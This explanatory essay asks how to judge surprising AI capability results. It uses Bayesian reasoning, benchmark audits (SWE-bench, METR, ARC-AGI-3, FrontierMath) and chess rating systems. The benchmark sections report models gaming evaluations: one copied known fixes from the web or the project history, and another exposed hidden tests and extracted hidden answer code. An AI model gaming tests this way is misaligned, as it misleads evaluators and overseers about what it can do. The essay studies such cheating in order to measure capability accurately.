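# Capability surprise: what to believe when a new AI system does more than anyone expected

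## What is a capability surprise, and whose surprise is it?

A capability surprise occurs when a newly encountered system can do more than its makers, its testers or the wider public thought it could. US defence planners used the term for adversaries' weapons and tactics. It also fits AI, because developers train a large model on one very general task and then test it to find out what else it can do.

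OpenAI announced GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text), in 2020. Dario Amodei, who helped develop it as OpenAI's vice president of research, told a conference in February 2023 that during training the team found it could speak Italian and write Python code, neither of which they had anticipated. After release, they learned from a user's tweet that it could also make websites in JavaScript. Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, quotes the press account, including Amodei's conclusion that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of its abilities.

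Suppose one prompt in 100,000 draws out some ability. A team that tries 10,000 prompts has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing it, while a million users who each try one prompt will see it about ten times.

In a later interview, *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Amodei explained why the Python mattered to him. He said conventional wisdom held that such models could not reason at all. Python made up perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the text that OpenAI had scraped from the web, and nobody had curated it, yet the model could write simple programs that existed nowhere on GitHub, the main public store of code. These recollections date from about three years later, and neither comes with a record of what the team had expected beforehand. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, gave Digital Trends a compatible account. She said users had found GPT-3 knowledgeable in domains she had not foreseen,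 although OpenAI had hoped for a more general-purpose model. So her colleagues expected breadth but did not know where it would show up.

### Capability and performance

A system's capability is what it can do under some reachable conditions, whether or not a given test brought it out. Its performance is what it did in a particular test, and this may understate or overstate its capability. GPT-3 could make JavaScript websites before anyone asked it to, so the tweet about it changed only what people knew.

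Elicitation closes that gap by using prompting, tools, computing budget and further training to bring out what a system can do. Matuschak notes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the user has the model work through a problem in steps, was discovered long after GPT-3 was developed. Further training complicates matters because a little may reveal an ability the system already had, while a lot will teach it a new one. There is no sharp line between the two, so calling an ability "reachable" always involves a judgement about how much effort to allow.

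The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, complain that the field evaluates capabilities without having asked what it means for a model to have one. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two possible answers. The first is that a model has a capability if it behaves the right way across a stated set of inputs. The second is that it has the capability if some circuit inside it can do the computation, even if that circuit seldom switches on. Someone who holds the second view will expect more hidden ability than someone who holds the first. The paper also distinguishes claims that a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present, which need different evidence.

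Absence is the hardest of them to establish. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) points out that a prompt that elicits an ability demonstrates it, but when a prompt fails, another might still succeed. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* uses lying as its example: one lie in a hundred tests is strong evidence that a model can lie, but no lies in a hundred tests is evidence only about those hundred situations. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats a capability as a probability of success on a task, and calculates that a model with no successes in 128 attempts could still have a true success rate of about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a user who makes a thousand attempts would get about 23 successes. This calculation accounts for bad luck with one prompt, but not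 for the possibility that the prompt itself is bad.

A single failure can also mislead. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that a model may miss an item it could handle because of ambiguous wording, unstable generation or an error in reading its answer, so the paper defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

### Exceeding what, and surprising whom

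A result is surprising only relative to a baseline, the level an observer compares it with. The usual baselines are an earlier system, a trend line, a forecast, human experts and the designers' own expectations. The same result can look quite different against each.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. The 13-billion version got 8% right and the full 175-billion version 80%. The large model's score was a shock compared with those of the smaller ones. Trend lines gave developers little help in predicting it, because the trend they could extrapolate was the model's average error in predicting text, which falls smoothly as models grow but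 is a poor guide to any one narrow skill. The paper compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day. A forecaster who believed that language models could not reason would have predicted a score near zero. Yet 80% is poor for a numerate adult with a pencil. A system can also outperform human experts without surprising anyone, as pocket calculators now do at addition.

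Observers with the same baseline may still track different quantities. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a model's share of correct sums can shoot up after the probability it assigns to the right answer has already climbed from one in a million to one in a thousand. Anyone tracking that probability would have had some warning.

People also differ in what they expect from the same evidence. GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, could continue a pattern. For example, given five English sentences with French translations, it would attempt to translate a sixth. Amodei and Midha's interview describes the translations as terrible, perhaps worse than swapping words with a dictionary. Some onlookers saw only a bad translation program, but Amodei's group saw a skill that nobody had trained for and correctly expected it to improve in larger models. Stanford HAI's *How Large Language Models Will Transform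 Science, Society, and AI*, a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants were surprised that scale alone had produced such behaviour. A laboratory usually knows more than the public, but not about everything. The Python surprised Amodei too, and OpenAI learned of the JavaScript websites from outsiders.

### Foreseen and not acted on

On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* published an article suggesting that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. Orville Wright wrote in his diary the same day that he and his brother had started assembling theirs. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, retells the story in *Capability Surprise* (2009) as a case of conventional wisdom getting it wrong. The report came out of the Board's summer 2008 study of how adversaries might surprise the United States, whether by adopting a new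 technology, fielding a familiar one unexpectedly fast, or using old equipment in a new way.

The Board sorted surprises into two groups. "Known" surprises, such as cyber attack, attacks in space and nuclear weapons, are those that the country should have seen coming and did not prepare for. "Surprising" surprises are those that somebody might have anticipated but that were buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities, too many for any government to pursue. The Board thought the main failure in both groups was in deciding which foreseen possibilities to act on, and how far. It cited Albert Einstein's 1939 warning to President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Roosevelt first responded with a study at $6,000 a year and did not act in earnest for two years. The Board proposed a standing office that would narrow the list of possible surprises to a few worrying ones,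 investigate those and bring options to the Secretary.

The report's evidence is more mixed than this finding suggests. It lists eighteen historical surprises with their causes, and it attributes nine of them, including Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001, at least partly to a failure of imagination. Both claims can be true, since an analyst may foresee an event that the people in charge never imagined. In that case, getting the right warning to the people in charge is as much of the problem as deciding what to do.

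The National Research Council's *Capability Surprise for U.S. Naval Forces* (2013) defines surprise, from an operational point of view, as an event or capability that could affect the outcome of a mission and "for which preparations are not in place". This definition doesn't involve probability, so a navy can be surprised in this sense by something its analysts thought almost certain, and ready for something they thought unlikely. Probability theory helps with the question of what to believe, which is different from the question of what to prepare for.

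### The idea in AI policy

AI policy took up the subject through machine-learning evidence like that from GPT-3. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic warned that a model's creators may be unaware of most of its capabilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) named the "unexpected capabilities problem", which is that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. The white paper had 24 authors from AI companies, universities and policy institutes.

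The paper gives three reasons for this. Specific skills sometimes improve abruptly as models grow, though the paper acknowledges that this claim is disputed. A general model could perform too many tasks for anyone to test them all. And its abilities keep changing after release, as customers train it on their own data, connect it to search engines and calculators, or find better prompts; the paper compares the model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. Rules aimed at known users in a few safety-critical industries may therefore miss the danger, and a developer cannot guard against a use it has not discovered. For these reasons, the paper calls for risk assessments before release and again whenever significant information about a model's capabilities comes to light.

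The Defense Science Board thought that somebody had nearly always foreseen the event, whereas Anderljung and colleagues thought that prediction and testing would often fail. Part of the disagreement disappears once we ask what exactly was unforeseen. In May 2026 Fortune (2026) described an interviewer asking Amodei and Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted. The question was prompted by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release widely. Dimon recalled having warned that AI would make cyber risk worse. Anderljung and colleagues had listed offensive cyber capabilities among their examples, and Amodei himself had worried publicly in 2023 about building a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it. This kind of ability was therefore a "known" surprise, since several people had foreseen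 it. They had not established when it would arrive or how strong it would be, and for that information the public depended on what Anthropic chose to disclose and when.

### Measuring surprise, and what it is worth

Probability theory separates how surprising a result is from how much an observer should learn from it. An observer's prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before the result, and her posterior is the probability after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. Bayes' rule ties them together most simply in odds, the chance for a hypothesis against the chance for its rival:

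posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Surprise can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability that the observer gave the event. An event she gave a 50% chance carries one bit of surprise, and an event she gave a 5% chance carries about 4.3 bits.

Suppose a tester sets a new model one hard programming task. If the model is able, it succeeds on tasks like this 80% of the time; if it is not, it succeeds by luck 4% of the time. It succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 80 to 4, or 20. An outsider who doubted the model and a laboratory that had watched it train would record the event like this:

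| Observer | Prior that the model is able | Probability given to a success | Surprise | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 10% (odds 1 to 9) | 11.6% | 3.1 bits | 69% (odds 20 to 9) |
| Laboratory | 90% (odds 9 to 1) | 72.4% | 0.5 bits | 99.4% (odds 180 to 1) |

Both multiply their odds by 20, but their surprise differs sixfold because they started with different priors. The outsider's surprise is therefore partly due to the outsider's own prior.

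Now suppose that the test software crashes on one run in twenty, whatever the model. A crash carries 4.3 bits of surprise, more than the success did for either observer. But it is no evidence about ability, because it is equally likely under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the outsider stays at 10%. Belief changes according to the difference in surprise between the two hypotheses. The success carries 4.6 bits if the model is unable and 0.3 if it is able, while the crash carries 4.3 bits either way.

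An unsurprising result can also call for a large change in belief. Had the model failed, the outsider would have been barely surprised (0.2 bits), but her probability that it could do the task should still have dropped from 10% to 2.3%, assuming competent elicitation. If the prompting were so poor that even an able model would fail 60% of the time, the same failure should lower that probability only to 6.5%.

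The Board observed that somebody had nearly always given a warning, but it reviewed only surprises that had occurred, so its table cannot show how many warnings came to nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody had warned of 95% of the events that happened and 90% of comparable events that never did. The existence of a warning would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, so a decision-maker who ignored it would have ignored very little evidence.

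A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't favour either hypothesis, but if it was very improbable under both, say 1 in 1,000, it suggests that the list of hypotheses is too short. If we add a third hypothesis, that the answers had leaked into the training data, and give it a prior of 1% and a 90% chance of producing the score, its posterior is about 90%.

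## Is the surprising result real?

In the last example, the list of hypotheses at first left out leaked answers. Observers can write a better list in advance, because a handful of explanations cover most false surprises. In each, something other than the ability produces the high score, which makes the score an artefact.

The standard case is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, would ask for a sum and Hans would tap out the answer with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery in 1904. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers themselves. Hans nearly always got these wrong, though he was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer. Pfungst worked out that questioners unintentionally leaned forward slightly as the tapping began and straightened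 up at the right number, and that Hans stopped when he saw them do it. The test worked because it removed one suspected cause, the questioner's knowledge of the answer, and changed nothing else, so a horse that could add would still have answered correctly.

Checks on AI systems follow the same plan.

| Rival explanation | Check | What a real ability predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers, met in training or found during the test | Set new private tasks; try to get the model to recite old answers; cut off the internet | The score holds on unseen tasks of equal difficulty |
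| Broken tasks or scoring | Have experts work through a sample and regrade it | Experts accept the answers that the scorer accepted |
| Cheating | Read the record of the model's steps; close the loophole and rerun | The model still succeeds with the loophole closed |
| Help from the harness (the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions) | Run the model in another harness, and a weaker model in the same one | The weaker model does not catch up |
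| Reporting the best of many runs | Fix the number of runs beforehand, then repeat | A fresh run lands near the reported score |

### What a passed check is worth

Suppose an observer gives a 5% chance that a new model has some ability. It then gets a result that an able model would get 80% of the time. A model without the ability would get it 4% of the time, through one artefact or another; call that 0.04 the artefact rate. Her posterior is

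(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.040 / 0.078 ≈ 51%

So a result with a likelihood ratio of 20 leaves her at roughly even odds. Suppose the tester then runs a check that most artefacts fail, and the result passes. If the check cuts the artefact rate from 0.04 to 0.005, the second term in the denominator falls to 0.00475 and her posterior rises to about 89%.

That calculation assumes that an able model always passes the check. If able models pass only 95% of the time, a pass still raises her estimate to about 89%, and a failure lowers it to about 6%. A failed check mostly cancels the evidence from the score, which returns her close to her prior of 5%, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

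The choice of check also matters. Say the artefact rate of 0.04 consists of 0.025 from leaked answers, 0.010 from faulty scoring and 0.005 from the harness. Ruling out the harness completely would raise the posterior only from 51% to 55%, while ruling out leaks would raise it to 74%. The tester should therefore start with the most likely artefact on the test in question, which for coding tests built from public software is usually a leak.

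### Coding tests with leaked answers and broken tasks

SWE-bench is a benchmark of real bug reports from public Python projects. The model gets a report and the code, and succeeds if its fix passes a set of hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers remove faulty problems and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability. The best score had reached 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark, for reasons it gives in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

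The company audited the 138 problems that o3, one of its earlier models, had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail that the report didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.

Such faults push scores down, but they can also help reveal when a model has seen the answers before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the bug report did not ask for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, spend up to 15 turns per problem trying to get three models from three companies to reveal the answers. All three could reproduce the reference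 fix, or the exact wording of the problem, for some tasks. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected code and the line numbers where it belonged.

Models recited some of the answers, but we can't tell from that how many points the leak added. OpenAI found that models that had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but didn't say by how much. The faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%, or slightly more with lucky guesses. The leading score was already close to that.

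OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind with 731 public tasks. The best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looks very much like a capability surprise. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks. A researcher working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a panel with five engineers reviewing each task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

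Some of the faults hid ability, as before, but others inflated scores because the tests checked too little of what the task asked for and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents named it in 4.1%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound one would score 70% from those alone, so a model that scored 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain most of those passes, but some probably came from guesswork, memory or copying.

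Copying turned out to be common. Cursor, a company that makes a coding assistant and its own models, had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, without knowing which had passed. According to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's stored history, which included the later correction. Jain's team then removed the history, blocked internet access except for software packages, and reran the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

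Opus 4.8 scored 73% in the sealed rerun, so it could apparently solve most of the problems whose answers it had copied. Discounting every answer that the audit identified as retrieved would have left it with about 32%. Some of the 73% may still come from memory, since sealing the environment doesn't stop a model from recalling answers it saw in training. Evaluators can also seal a benchmark from the start. When the research organisation Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it blocks network access and deletes all project history later than the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

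### Three readings of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had to decide how to count cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Its main measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, Sol's provisional submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

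| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given; beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20, while the interval under the standard rule spans a factor of eight. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that Sol couldn't do any of those tasks, which Cursor's rerun suggests can be far too harsh. Counting them as successes credits Sol with all of those tasks, which is surely too generous. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a long horizon, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of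 full-time work.

Under the standard rule, Sol's result of 11.3 hours was no surprise. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released months earlier, and below Claude Mythos. Under the most generous rule, Sol was far ahead of every other model. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

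That is a sensible use of a prior, but the trend can't show whether this model has broken it, and the other scores came from OpenAI, whose legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post. (METR says the review did not lead it to change any conclusion.) A rerun with the loopholes closed would be much better evidence. The tester's wording may also matter. METR believes that prompts and task instructions influence how often a model cheats, and Jain saw more attempts when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

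### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher by using fewer actions relative to human players. In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same private games. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, ran both tests and reports the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

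In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built for its own models. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

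News coverage mostly compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* noted that the two scores came from different harnesses and that TNW's own launch story had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still an enormous gain, but eightfold rather than thirteenfold.

Whether the 99.9% is an artefact depends on what the second harness supplies. In July, OpenAI had looked into why Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but fail at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced the problem to memory. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long.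 With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

So the extra help is memory of the model's own thinking, and it contains no solutions. It isn't enough by itself, since Sol scored far below Astra with much the same help, though the comparison is rough because Sol played the public games. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding that the harness caused a low score, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra confirm that the effect is large. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers cannot use the Provider Adapter. This is a good reason to rank companies by the Standard harness, but it doesn't affect whether Astra can play the games. OpenAI also says that it uses the same two settings in its own products.

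### Errors that hid ability in FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath consists of several hundred very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished, with the hardest in a group called Tier 4. Mathematicians wrote and reviewed all the problems. A second review of a random sample found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correcting, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gave 7% as the original estimate of erroneous problems. Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final count in June was 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 of the original 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed.

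Scores then went up for every model, and the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is what one would expect if the answer keys had been wrong. A FrontierMath answer is a specific mathematical object, often a large number, and a program compares it with the key. A wrong key causes a correct answer to fail but will hardly ever match a wrong answer by accident, so the errors mostly made models look less capable than they were. The inflated scores came from benchmarks like SWE-bench Pro, where a test can be too lenient.

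It is less clear how much ability the errors hid. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that collects figures from several places, reports that GPT-5.5 rose from about 35.4% on the old Tier 4 to 72.5% on the new one, and credits most of the rise to the corrections. The old score equals 17 problems. Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4, so the corrections could have raised the score to at most 29 of about 41 private problems, or 71%. To come close to the reported score through the corrections alone, GPT-5.5 would have had to solve every corrected problem and lose none of the others. Different settings or a lucky run probably also contributed.

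The other worry with FrontierMath is a leak, because OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of it. Digital Applied reports that Epoch withholds 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI, which makes it possible to test for a leak. If leaked answers were helping an OpenAI model, it would do better on the problems OpenAI has than on the withheld ones, by a wider margin than other companies' models do.

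### The best of many runs

A model's score varies from run to run, and the highest of several runs is more likely to be a lucky one. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 100 tasks. Its average score is 50%, and single runs typically vary by about 5 points either way. If a developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best score, the published score will average about 58%. Even if the developer reports that score honestly, a repeat will probably come out lower.

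The same thing happens across tests. In the worked example, a model without the ability had a 4% chance of producing the striking result. If a developer runs such a model on 20 unrelated tests, each with the same 4% artefact rate, the chance of at least one striking result is 56%. An outsider who hears only about the striking result should use 56% as the artefact rate instead of 4%, so her 5% prior can rise to 9% at most.

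Two Stanford researchers accused OpenAI of something like this after Astra's launch. According to Live Science, they called it "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing budgets until the score peaks. They objected that several published figures changed around the launch. One was the ARC-AGI-3 score, which was 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.9% on the live site. Both numbers match ARC Prize's results, the first at maximum reasoning effort and the second at the setting two steps below. The published figure is the best of six results, which average 98.3%, so choosing the best added less than two points, while the choice of harness made more than twenty times as much difference.

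Repeated attempts are less of a concern if every success can be verified. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduces a benchmark of 68 significant open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. None of the problems had a known solution in August 2026, so a model whose training data ended earlier could not have learned one. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so an invalid proof gets no credit. Each model gets one attempt per problem and a budget of $300.

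Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied set-ups, which raised its total to 5. This cost over $220,000 in computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the first run. Epoch reports the 5 separately and keeps the 3% from the first run as the score. A Lean proof can hardly pass by luck, so all five successes show that Astra can solve those problems. The 3% indicates how often to expect success on an ordinary attempt. Astra solved two of the five problems only once in three attempts each, so a single run could easily have missed them.

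### Dismissing a real result

In the first game of his 1997 rematch against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, the world champion Garry Kasparov saw it make a rook move with no visible purpose. According to the best-known account, in the statistician Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), a program fault had made Deep Blue pick a move at random. Kasparov and his team reportedly spent the evening analysing the move and decided that the machine had looked some twenty moves ahead. The evidence for the fault is good, since Silver interviewed Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, who described it. The effect on Kasparov is more doubtful. He won that game, lost the next and eventually lost the match. Popular versions blame the strange move, but Kasparov has denied that it unsettled him.

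Some Go players made the reverse mistake in 2016. In the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's move 37 went against what players learn from childhood. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes David Silver, a leader of the AlphaGo project, who remembers that some players thought the human operator had put the stone in the wrong place. The move turned out to be excellent, and Go players now use the idea. The same collection mentions quantum optics experiments proposed by an algorithm, which researchers first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 stories for being surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often a dismissed result turns out to be real.

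In both matches, the people who ran the machine could have settled the question at once by looking at its records, which the players could not see. Testers of current models can often read such records themselves. When Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, did unusually well on Cursor's hardest, vaguest coding tasks, Cursor's team suspected it might be cheating. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one of them recalls thinking that the model was either very smart or cheating. The team read the record of its reasoning on the hardest tasks and decided that it was finding real solutions. This is weak evidence about Fable 5 because the source is a promotional page for the model, although Cursor had good reason to know what copying looks like.

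Even if artefacts are common, a startling score is still some evidence of a real capability before anybody confirms it. If the artefact rate in the worked example were five times higher, 0.20 instead of 0.04, the likelihood ratio would fall from 20 to 4. The result would still raise the 5% prior to 17%, so a sceptic who dismissed every such result would be wrong about one time in six. Three such results would raise 5% to 77% if the tests' artefacts were independent of one another. If all three tests used the same public code, though, a single leak could have produced all three scores, and the second and third would add very little.

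## How far should one sound result move the estimate of ability?

Most abilities come in degrees, though the worked examples so far have treated them as yes-or-no. A tester who has ruled out the likely artefacts still has to decide how far a new score should move the estimate. That depends a good deal on how well anyone knew the system's level beforehand. Chess organisers face the same problem when an unknown player beats a strong one, and they use formulas to decide how far to move the player's rating.

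### Newcomers and veterans

Arpad Elo's rating system, from the early 1960s, moves a player's rating in proportion to the gap between the actual result and the expected one. A player rated 1500 should score about 5% against one rated 2000. If the weaker player wins, a common version of the system raises their rating by about 30 points, whether it was their first game or their thousandth. Mark Glickman, the statistician who designed a successor called Glicko, objects in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* that Elo's system treats all ratings as equally precise, which he sees as a fundamental weakness.

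Glicko gives each player a second number, the rating deviation. It works like a standard deviation, so a player's real strength probably lies within two deviations of the rating. According to FooSkill's *Rating system*, the manual for one program that uses the method, newcomers start at 1500 with a deviation of 350, which is also the maximum, and the deviation shrinks as games accumulate. After a single game, the update is

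new rating = r + q × V × g × (s − E)

where r is the old rating, s is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and

- q = (ln 10) / 400 ≈ 0.00576, a constant that sets the scale;
- g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²D² / π²), where D is the opponent's deviation, so that g falls below 1 when the opponent's rating is unreliable;
- E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(r − r′) / 400)), the expected result against an opponent rated r′;
- V = 1 / (1/RD² + q²g²E(1 − E)), where RD is the player's own deviation. V is the square of the player's new deviation.

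Suppose two players, both rated 1500, each face an opponent rated 2000 with a deviation of 50. One player is a newcomer, and the other is a veteran whose deviation is also 50. For both players, g is 0.988 and E is 0.055.

| Player | Deviation before | Rating after a win | Rating after a loss | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 350 | 2046 | 1468 | 319 |
| Veteran | 50 | 1513 | 1499 | 49.9 |

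The same win moves the newcomer about 40 times as far, because V is about 40 times as large. The newcomer's 1500 was little more than a placeholder, and one game can barely change a rating based on a record as long as the veteran's. Glicko's formula is an approximation that overshoots in a case this extreme. The full Bayesian calculation on the same assumptions puts the newcomer at about 1910. Both methods put the veteran at 1513.

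Before the game, an observer should have given the newcomer about a 14% chance of winning, since a person with no record may turn out to be strong, and the veteran less than 6%. A win by the veteran is more surprising, but as with the software crash in the earlier example, the observer should learn less from it.

The opponent's record matters too. ICCF (2025), the international federation for correspondence chess, explains that it bases its ratings on Glicko because a result against somebody with only a few rated games should hardly change one's rating. If the 2000-rated opponent had a deviation of 350, the newcomer would rise only to about 1843. In AI testing the benchmark takes the opponent's place, so a high score on a new benchmark whose difficulty nobody has established should likewise move the estimate of ability less.

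Close matches are the most informative because the term E(1 − E) is largest when both sides are equally likely to win. A game between equals gives almost five times as much information as the mismatch above. Ten games against well-established 1500-rated opponents would cut the newcomer's deviation from 350 to about 106. A tester with a limited budget should therefore choose tasks that the system has a fair chance of either passing or failing.

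The first model from an unknown laboratory, or the first that a known laboratory trains with a new method, resembles the newcomer. A minor revision of a model that testers have studied for months resembles the veteran, though less closely, because retraining can change a model overnight and chess players rarely change that fast. Glicko partly allows for change by increasing a player's rating deviation during inactivity. An observer of AI can similarly widen her prior each time a developer retrains a model.

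### When the result and the prior conflict

The veteran would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of beating five 2000-rated opponents in a row. If it happened, a tournament director would suspect that the player had changed or that someone else was playing, but Glicko's formula would raise the rating only to 1566. Glickman's later version, Glicko-2, adds a volatility figure that rises when a player's results become erratic, which lets the rating move faster.

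The rating moves so little because the formula assumes that a player's true strength follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the current rating. The bell curve has thin tails, meaning it gives almost no probability to values far from the centre. The shape of the tails has little effect on the new estimate when a result is close to what the observer expected, but almost entirely determines it when the result is far away.

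For example, an observer might expect an ability of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and then see a test result of 4, with a standard error of 1. If both distributions are normal, her new estimate is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.71. This is odd, because neither the prior nor the test supported 2. Both 0 and 4 are now almost three standard deviations from the estimate, so she has concluded that her expectation and the test were each wrong by the same large amount.

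The results change if she uses the Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. About 1 in 6 of its values lie more than four units from the centre, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for a normal distribution.

| Prior | Test error | Estimate after a reading of 4 | Estimate after a reading of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Normal | Heavy-tailed | 0.56 | 0.20 |
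| Heavy-tailed | Normal | 3.44 | 9.80 |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | 2.0, with peaks near 0.3 and 3.7 | 5.0, with peaks near 0.1 and 9.9 |

The statistician Philip Dawid worked out the general conditions for this in 1973. Roughly, when a reading is extreme enough, the source with the heavier tail loses its influence on the estimate. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) review later research in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* and warn that the known results cover fairly simple models, not the complicated ones that statisticians use routinely.

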